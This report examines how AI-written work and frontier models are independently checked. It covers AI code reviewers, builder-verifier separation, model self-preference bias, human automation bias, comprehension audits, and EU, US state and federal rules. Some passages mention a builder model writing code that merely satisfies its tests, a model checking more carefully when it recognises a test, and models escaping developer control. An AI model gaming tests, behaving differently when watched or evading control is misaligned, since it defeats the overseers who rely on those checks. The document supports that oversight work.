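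Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks. Gyges objects that a bank can't send its supervisor home, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access at any time, and concludes that METR is no meaningful check. That goes too far, since METR has already published criticism that Anthropic's own staff missed or left out. If Anthropic ended the arrangement after a critical report, outsiders would notice and draw their own conclusions. They would be much less likely to notice if an evaluator softened a report to keep their access. A contract could reduce that temptation by fixing the length of the evaluators' stay and requiring the company to publish its reasons for ending it early.

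## Can AI systems perform the checks?

Outside assessors and a developer's own staff both have more and more AI-written work to check. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to AI. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude writes more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, and that engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. According to Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, OpenAI's researchers were running 3.1 workdays of AI agents' work for every human workday by mid-August.

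On current evidence, AI systems can do much of the searching for faults, but nobody has shown that they can safely decide what is good enough to release.

Some companies have already handed over much of the checking to AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out in June 2025 to double its engineers' output with AI. By April 2026, the company had about three times as many pull requests (proposed code changes) as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them.

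| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat. That is mildly reassuring, but a company reverses a change only when somebody notices a problem.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He et al., 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 past changes to open-source software, each containing a bug that people had since found and fixed. The reviewers were not told that the changes contained bugs, and only their top five comments on each change counted.

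The best AI reviewer, which used Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Opus 5 also found 64.2% of the bugs that people had discovered only after the change was part of the software, so an AI reviewer can catch many of the bugs that human reviewers miss.

The AI reviewers did worse on large changes. Their performance also fell by up to 25.5% on private code from a large company, where more bugs depended on knowledge of the wider system. The score doesn't account for false alarms.

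### Separating the builder from the verifier

An AI agent that writes a program often writes its tests too. If it misreads the specification, the program and the tests may agree with each other and both be wrong. Sion and April therefore propose three separate roles. A builder writes the program, a verifier gathers evidence about it, and a person decides whether the evidence is sufficient. Their process has five steps:

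1. Before any code exists, a person approves a "Verification Contract". It turns each requirement into claims that could prove false, and states what evidence each claim needs. For example, "users can read only their own documents" becomes a claim that no search, list or export by one user ever returns another user's document.
2. The verifier writes tests from the specification without seeing the code. Nobody may change these tests afterwards.
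3. The verifier then reads the code and adds tests. It also puts small deliberate errors into copies of the program to see whether the tests notice them.
4. When a test fails, the builder learns which input caused the failure and what went wrong, but never sees the test. This makes it harder to write code that merely satisfies the test. The verifier doesn't repair anything, because it would then be checking its own work.
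5. A report lists what the verifier confirmed, what failed and what remains untested. A person makes the release decision.

The proposal also adapts IEEE's three kinds of independence. For technical independence, the verifier must not see the builder's conversation or reasoning. For managerial independence, the builder's software must not be able to start, configure or stop the verifier. Financial independence becomes independence of incentives, so nobody may reward the verifier for approving the program.

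Sion and April tested part of this process on three small services: one for documents and payments, one for room bookings and one for equipment loans. They registered their main hypotheses before the main experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. The verifier was either the same model without access to the builder's conversation, or GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. The researchers then ran the builder's and verifiers' tests on versions of the services with 46 planted faults. AI models from two other companies had written two of the services, including their faults.

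| Who wrote the tests | What the tester saw | Planted faults found | Tests that wrongly failed a correct program |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder | Specification and its own code | 85.1% | 0.6% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification only | 90.6% | 1.9% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification and code | 93.7% | 1.0% |
| Same model, fresh context | Specification first, then code | 95.4% | 0.7% |
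| GPT-5.5 | Specification first, then code | 85.1% | 2.3% |

The fresh verifier that used both phases did better than the builder on 11 faults, worse on one, and the same on the other 34. If there were no real difference between them, a split this uneven would occur about 0.6% of the time.

The builder had mostly failed to test things it had programmed correctly. For example, when a customer retries a payment, the service should recognise the retry even if the customer has logged in again. The builder got this right every time but never tested it, so a later change could have broken it without anyone noticing.

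GPT-5.5 did worse than the fresh copy of Claude on 13 faults and better on none. The experiment compared only one pair of models, so GPT-5.5 may just be a weaker tester. The builder also never misread the specification, and all its finished programs were correct. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether a model from another provider is better at catching a misreading that two copies of the same model would share.

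The evidence for a fresh context is also limited. The fresh verifier and the builder had different results on only 12 of the 46 faults, and there was no difference on the equipment loans service. The verifiers worked from the specification, so the contract and the final report remain untested. Because the builder produced no faulty programs, it is unknown how often the process would stop one.

If any failed test blocked a release, the two-phase verifier would have blocked 14 of the 15 correct programs. Most of the false alarms came from the researchers' software, which couldn't run one common type of test and recorded each as a failure. With that problem fixed, the verifier would still have blocked eight correct programs.

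Even if only 0.7% of tests are wrong, a program that faces 100 independent tests has about a 50% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰). A person therefore needs to see which tests the builder disputes and why. In the experiment, the defect was discovered because a builder rejected the false alarms and explained that the tests were running without their inputs.

### Shared blind spots

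A model that checks its own work in a fresh session starts without its earlier reasoning but has the same training. *Verify and Protect Before You Trust* (Tam, 2026), a guide for national statistical offices, ranks three kinds of checker. The weakest is a fresh session of the same model, which can't catch an error that the model makes consistently. A model from another provider is stronger. The strongest is a check outside AI, such as real data with a known answer or a person who had no part in the work. The guide requires the checker to be at least a model from another provider.

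Sion and April's result neither supports nor refutes that requirement, because the builder made no errors that the two models could have shared. Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes without ever meeting, and two models trained on much of the same text could do so too. A company could start with a fresh context, which is easy to arrange, and use a check that doesn't rely on AI wherever a shared misreading would be dangerous.

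Models also favour their own output. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every model asked to rank medical answers ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the bias, and the models favoured answers from their own model family about as much as their own answers.

*Who Judges Matters* (2026) warns that a model might rank its own answers highly because they are better, not because it is biased. Comparing several judges' rankings of the same answer, as the medical study did, largely avoids mistaking quality for bias. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, every model showed some bias, but GPT-4o showed little.

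This bias matters most when a verifier has to give an opinion, for instance on whether a safety argument is convincing, and less when a program either passes or fails a test. Yang and colleagues used models from three companies to judge whether a reviewer had found the known bug, and took the majority vote, which agreed closely with human judgement on 40 samples. But these judges were given the right answer, which a verifier usually doesn't have.

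### What developers disclose about their validators

Outsiders can rarely tell whether the checker in an AI agent is independent. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers and the rest mostly technical and governance documents. They counted a checker as independent only if the document showed that it was separate from the part of the agent that acts or used meaningfully different evidence. Running the same model again did not automatically qualify.

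| What the document describes | Clear | Partial | Unclear | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tools the agent can use | 40 | 15 | 8 | 0 |
| A record of what the agent did | 37 | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| A check before an action with serious consequences | 6 | 40 | 12 | 4 |
| An independent validator | 4 | 36 | 20 | 2 |

The last two rows each leave out one document to which the question didn't apply. The figures show how little a buyer can learn from public descriptions. They don't measure how common independent validators are, because the researchers chose detailed documents, one person did the coding, and developers may have unpublished controls. Shi and DiFranzo want developers to state who or what validates the work, what evidence the validator receives, how that evidence differs from the agent's own, and what happens when the check fails.

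### The person who signs off

Human approval is a weak safeguard if the person approves whatever the system produces. Automation bias is people's tendency to accept an automated system's output without looking for evidence against it.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Although the participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, they found and fixed the fault in only 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether the work is sound.

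Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these faults and beginners fixed 17%, though each group had only six or seven people. Experience with AI agents made no difference. Seeing the agent fail openly seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults in the task right after an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

Careful reading also takes time. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. The reviewers in He and colleagues' study had twice as many changes to read. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. *Waypoint* (2026) cites similar evidence that people who repeatedly review agents' work approve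 more of it and comment less. Better work by the agents might explain part of this trend.

The reviewer may also depend on the system's own account of its work. Shi and DiFranzo point out that a person who sees only the agent's summary can miss the same things the agent missed. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes an agent that links a small change to the wrong problem. If a person accepts the link, later agents summarise the wrong problem and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise. Some of the AI reviewers that Yang and colleagues tested also accepted misleading descriptions of a change. Whoever signs off should therefore see the requirement, the change and the failed tests as well as the summary.

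### Comprehension audits

A signature doesn't show that the signatory understood the work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." The paper proposes testing whether the people responsible for AI-produced research understand it.

An auditor, preferably from outside the company, picks a piece of work such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. The auditor studies it without telling the team, then calls a meeting of up to about 90 minutes at short notice. Team members explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer questions. Every important part must have at least one team member who can explain it. Nobody has to explain why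 a neural network behaves as it does, since often no one in the field can.

If the team fails, the company pauses any release that depends on the work until the team has closed the gap. A unit that fails repeatedly loses its authority to release anything. Individuals face no punishment, which should make them more willing to admit that they don't know.

The auditors can check a random sample. If teams would fail 10% of all possible audits, 22 random audits give a 90% chance of finding at least one failure. If they would fail 5%, the auditors need 45 audits for the same chance.

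Nobody has tried these audits at a frontier developer. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take two auditors three months and use about 150 hours of the company's staff time, which is a small commitment for a large developer. But if the pilot found no gaps, nobody could tell whether the staff understood everything or the auditors asked easy questions. A company could reduce this doubt by including a few pieces of work that it knows nobody has read closely.

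Bodkin and colleagues also accept that these auditors could have the same conflicts of interest as other assessors, and that competition may push companies to weaken the audits. The audits can't replace testing, because a team can understand work that is incorrect. Under the proposed grading, an error of scientific judgement isn't a failure, so a team could pass by clearly explaining a flawed experiment.

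### What to delegate and what to reserve for people

| Task | What AI can do | What people keep |
|---|---|---|
| Testing against a specification | Write and run the tests, in a fresh context and before seeing the code | Approving what the tests must demonstrate |
| Looking for bugs | Review every change | Reading large changes and those that depend on the wider system |
| Finding unclear requirements | Raise questions | Deciding what the requirement means, and looking for questions the AI missed |
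| Judging work without a clear right answer | Give a first opinion, using models from several companies | Checking a sample, and settling disputes |
| Deciding on release | Assemble the evidence and recommend | Accepting the remaining risk |

The entry on unclear requirements reflects a mixed result. Sion and April's verifiers raised at least one question in 91.1% of the runs in which they started from the specification. But none asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, which was the open question in the researchers' example.

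Sion and April let only people judge whether the specification captures what users need and whether the untested risks are acceptable. A builder that made either judgement would be certifying its own work. Tam also requires a person to choose the method and the pass mark before testing begins.

Bodkin and colleagues go furthest, arguing that people should understand and approve any AI work that improves AI systems until somebody produces a strong safety case for removing this human oversight. Some researchers and at least one start-up, Recursive, are pursuing fully automated AI research, but Bodkin and colleagues say that these groups also acknowledge that making it safe is an unsolved problem.

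A company that delegates the search for faults to an AI verifier should keep planting new faults to measure how many the verifier finds. The planted faults should look like ordinary mistakes, because a model that recognises a test may check more carefully than it normally does.

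## What do laws, standards and voluntary agreements require?

A company that voluntarily plants faults to test its verifier, or lets METR read its records, can stop when a launch date gets close. Few laws yet require such checks. The European Union (EU) will make sellers of some high-risk AI systems wait for an outside body's approval, but it won't require this of frontier model developers. In the United States, Illinois is the only state that will require outside audits of frontier developers, and its auditors won't be able to delay a release.

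| Instrument | What must be checked | When | By whom | How it defines independence | What follows from a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, provider's own assessment | Whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements | Before sale, from 2 December 2027 | The provider | No separation required | No lawful sale; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, notified body | The same | Before sale, from 2 December 2027 (biometrics) or 2 August 2028 (products such as medical devices) | An approved outside body | No part in the system's design, and no consultancy for the provider | No certificate, so no lawful sale |
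| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models | Before release, and while the model is in use | The provider and, usually, outside evaluators | Evaluators must be independent; internal assurance goes to the board or a similar body | The provider reduces the risk, or holds or withdraws the model |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risks, under the developer's own published framework | Since 1 January 2026 | The developer | Not defined | Penalty of up to $1 million |
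| New York RAISE Act | The same | From 1 January 2027 | The developer | Not defined | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 | Whether the developer has substantially complied with the law | Every year from 1 January 2028 | An outside auditor | No financial interest on either side, and no fee that depends on the result | The audit report describes it; penalties as in New York |
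| California SB 813 | Nothing compulsory | Designation of verifiers by 2028 | Verifiers designated by the state | Verifiers must demonstrate it to the state | No compulsory evaluation to fail |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Risks of an AI system, against state standards | Pilot, enacted in May 2026 | Up to five verifiers approved by the state | Left to the approval process | The company goes without a possible advantage in court |
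| June 2026 executive order | National security risks of the most advanced models | Up to 30 days before release | The federal government | Not defined | Nothing binding, because taking part is voluntary |
| White House accord | Whether a company's safety controls work | Auditor hired by 31 December 2026 | An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee | Not defined | The company should fix the problem; no penalty |

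### The EU's two routes for high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk, including screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and marking exams. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. This is mostly verification, as this report uses the term, because it compares the system with the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight.

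For most of the listed uses, the provider does the assessment itself. It confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and checks that it designed the system as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration and keeps the documents for ten years in case the authorities ask for them. NIST recommends that the staff who do the assessment be separate from those who built the system, but the procedure doesn't require this.

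Other systems need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority approves and monitors. The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and can see the training and test data. It can run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can also ask for access to the model itself, but only after other methods have proved insufficient. The provider can't lawfully sell the system without the notified body's certificate.

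Who assesses an AI system in the EU depends on its use. A provider of a biometric system, such as one that identifies people by their faces, may assess the system itself if it has fully applied the EU's official technical standards. Otherwise, a notified body must assess it. AI in products that already have their own safety laws is assessed under those laws. For example, a sepsis alarm sold in Europe would normally count as a medical device that needs assessment by a notified body.

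A notified body must have had no part in designing or marketing the system, and it may not consult for the provider. These rules are stricter than anything in US law so far, but the provider still chooses and pays the notified body, just as the factories in Gujarat chose and paid their auditors. The Act makes it harder to shop around for a lenient one by requiring applicants to declare that they haven't made the same application to another notified body, and by requiring notified bodies to tell one another about refusals.

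None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards weren't ready. That was a fair reason, since a provider can't verify a system against an unfinished standard, but the delay leaves buyers relying on providers' word for longer.

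A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning, the Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented in advance, so whether loosening one filter counts as substantial will probably depend on what the provider told the assessor to expect.

### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", so frontier models don't go through either route merely because they are powerful. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it, and reduce any risks this reveals. The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, details how a provider can do this. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined to when it came out, but a provider that doesn't sign must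 show another way that it complies with the Act.

The Code creates an internal checkpoint. A provider should develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable under criteria it set beforehand. If they aren't acceptable, it has to add safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. The provider sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining its reasoning when it releases the model, so somebody outside the company can examine the decision, but normally only after the company has made it.

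The Code separates the people in a company who own a risk from those who monitor it and those who assure the board that the whole process works. This is close to the three lines model. The Code gives the head of internal audit as an example of who might provide the assurance, and the company may add outside assurance where appropriate.

The Code is firmer about testing, which qualified independent evaluators should do in addition to the provider's own staff. A provider can do without independent evaluators if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the provider searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and found nobody qualified. In the second case, it should allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, so the second exception could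 easily become the usual case.

The Commission can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order a provider to withdraw a model. It has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

### California and New York

US states have focused on making developers publish what they do. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an emerging patchwork of state laws. The laws for frontier developers are fairly similar, however, because California's SB 53, New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share a core template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

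All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, and a report before they release a new model. They must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in the other two states.

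A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve something like a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control. A sepsis alarm that missed two thirds of cases in hospitals across the country wouldn't qualify, and neither would a hiring tool that wrongly rejected thousands of applicants.

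In California and New York, the developer must describe how it uses outsiders to assess these risks, but neither law requires an audit or any particular use of outsiders. The laws help outsiders mainly by making developers put their promises in dated public documents, which a journalist or prosecutor can compare with what the developer later does. They do little about failures that a developer hides, because the developer also writes the reports.

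### Illinois and the yearly audit

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, and the governor signed it in early July 2026. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

From 1 January 2028, each large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the main rules:

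- The auditor needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of working with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety.
- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer can pay for the audit, but the payment can't depend on the result.
- The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may forbid copying and note-taking, and may insist that the auditor read the material on its premises.
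- The report describes any material deviation from the law, explains why it happened and recommends improvements. It also lists the auditor's conflicts of interest and describes the methods used.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy.

The report must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for them have real power. This could be the most useful part of the law, because outsiders rarely learn whether a company's internal checkers can stop anything. If a safety officer objected to three releases and the chief executive overruled every objection, an auditor who read the minutes could report that, unless the developer redacts it.

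However, the audit establishes only whether the developer complied with the law, which largely requires following the developer's own framework. If the framework requires a new test whenever engineers loosen a filter, the auditor should report a missing test as a deviation, but without that requirement there may be nothing to report. Any finding could also arrive months after the release.

The ban on financial interests also doesn't cover an auditor's hope of being hired again next year, and it's unclear whether it covers donations from a developer's employees, like those Transluce receives.

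Auditors should follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Unlike accounting, frontier safety has hardly any such standards. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage of auditors, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done a formal audit. The 2028 start date gives both groups some time to learn.

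The law also applies to models that only the company's own staff use. The Illinois General Assembly's text defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a report due before deployment would not cover internal use. Developers must therefore send the state a summary of the risks of internal use, normally every quarter. They must also give employees an anonymous way to report problems, and give those who report one monthly updates on the investigation.

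The Illinois penalties are small for a large developer. The maximum for a repeat violation is $3 million, about half an hour's revenue for a developer that makes $50 billion a year. A fine of 3% of turnover under the AI Act would be $1.5 billion for the same developer. It could easily afford the Illinois penalty to avoid an embarrassing audit, so the publicity from a violation will probably matter more than the fine.

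### Independent verification organisations

Several US states are creating a legal category called the independent verification organisation (IVO). An IVO is an expert body, usually with a state licence, that judges whether an AI system meets stated safety requirements. Kalkar and colleagues compared the US laws and bills on IVOs as of October 2026.

California's SB 813, enacted in September 2026, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate organisations as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. Organisations that want to act as IVOs need the designation by 2028, but developers don't have to hire one. A companion law, AB 1405, requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029.

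Use of California's licensed verifiers will therefore be voluntary, while Illinois will require audits but have no body to license the auditors. A developer could hire a California IVO for its Illinois audit if the IVO meets the Illinois rules on competence and money, but it could also hire an auditor that no state has examined.

Connecticut's HB 5222, passed in May 2026, set up a voluntary pilot in which the state can approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs) to assess AI systems against state standards. A verified company may be able to use the result as supporting evidence if it is sued. This could attract companies that would otherwise see no benefit in verification. But a company that mainly wants protection in court has little reason to choose a strict verifier, so the state will have to keep checking the IVOs' work.

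The other measures are at earlier stages:

- Virginia's HB 797, enacted in April 2026, only orders a study of whether IVOs would be useful.
- Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, would create a voluntary licence that the state could revoke if an IVO lost its independence or its methods became obsolete.
- The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft from June 2026, would have licensed IVOs audit frontier models twice a year. It would also override some state laws and protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct.
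- The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by IVOs licensed through the Commerce Department.

Either federal measure would combine mandatory assessment with licensing, which no state has done yet. The discussion draft's protection from lawsuits seems unwise, because an IVO that can't be sued for carelessness has less reason to be careful.

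Kalkar and colleagues worry that most of these measures address frontier models and catastrophes, while a hospital or an employer needs to know how a system works in its own setting. They propose deciding case by case whether an IVO is necessary, based on factors such as how severe the harm could be and how easily it could be reversed. For some systems, the developer's own tests would be enough.

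They also propose rules for what happens when a company won't hand over evidence. Before testing, the IVO would record the question it is asking, the version it is testing and the information it needs. If the company objected, it would have to suggest an alternative, and an impartial arbitrator would make a binding decision. If the company still didn't provide the information, the IVO could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company couldn't get a clean report by withholding documents.

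Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer for data about its own automated system. The agency failed to answer the state auditor's data requests completely and on time, which hampered the audits. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose requiring developers to give information directly to the independent verification organization (IVO) that assesses a customer's system. Illinois gives auditors a right to the necessary materials, but Latham & Watkins' account of the law mentions no arbitrator who could quickly settle what is necessary.

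### Federal testing before release

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security" (EY, *Trump administration executive action alert*, 2026). Under the order, developers can let the federal government examine their most advanced models before release. The government has up to 30 days to look for national security risks (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). The White House described the order as a way for developers to share "cutting-edge cyber models" and stressed that it would not oversee all new models.

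Government testers can use knowledge that private evaluators lack, such as classified information about how attackers work. But developers take part in government testing voluntarily, so a company can release a model without waiting for the results or despite them.

The order also raises a different problem of independence. The director of the National Security Agency has a leading role in deciding which models qualify for review. Juan Londono, an analyst at the libertarian-leaning Cato Institute, supported the order overall but told O'Brien that the government could use this discretion against companies it is in conflict with. Anthropic was in a legal dispute with the administration at the time but still welcomed the order, as did OpenAI and Google. Published criteria for choosing models would reduce the risk without weakening the reviews.

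### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, goes beyond testing before release. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers:

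1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should prevent models from breaking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
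4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved in the other layers, and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

This structure is good on paper. It covers training as well as release, and it gives the board several sources of information. Schuett found no frontier developer publicly doing the latter through internal audit in 2024. However, the structure isn't an oversight checkpoint, because it doesn't state what result is good enough or whether work must stop while the company fixes a problem.

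The original text had no dates. After a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same date to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

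Because of the order of these dates, a company may hire its auditor a month before it has minimum standards for the auditor to apply. If the company then asks the auditor to help write those standards, the auditor would later be judging its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about this kind of conflict. The accord doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai wants minimum qualifications for auditors, disclosure of business relationships before the work starts, and outside review of the auditors' quality.

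Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI audits, and would profit from rules that favour accredited auditors, which is a reason for caution about accreditation in particular. Requiring accreditation could also keep out research groups such as METR that know more about frontier models than most audit firms. But the gap is real, since the accord has no equivalent of even the short Illinois rule on financial interests.

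Accreditation and new standards may help more with ordinary business software. Desai mentions a joint offering from the accountants' association AICPA and the certifier AIUC that combines an established audit of security controls with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. Quarterly tests suit systems that change often, but an agent could pass them and still run on a frontier model that nobody outside the model's developer has examined closely.

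### The case for voluntary measures

Trump called the industry accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised working with companies instead of regulating them.

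Speed is the best reason to prefer a voluntary agreement. The companies promised to hire auditors about three months after signing the accord, a year before the Illinois audits start. Companies can also change a voluntary standard quickly when testing methods improve, whereas a law that specifies today's methods may soon need amending. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, sees the companies' commitments as a path towards a standard for self-regulation and in many ways a positive step, but acknowledges that they leave other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

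The companies also have an interest in making the accord work. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke at the White House about the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. The accord would do more for that confidence if the six companies published their auditors' names, terms and findings. They could agree to do this at one of the regular meetings they have promised to hold.

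Voluntary rules are weakest when following them becomes expensive. A company that misses a deadline under the accord faces bad publicity and perhaps the president's displeasure, but no fine. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

Illinois already allows a developer to comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the state's own rules, if the responsible state agency has designated the federal standards as substantially equivalent. The accord in its present form would be a poor candidate for that designation, because it has no test of independence and does not require publication of the auditor's findings.
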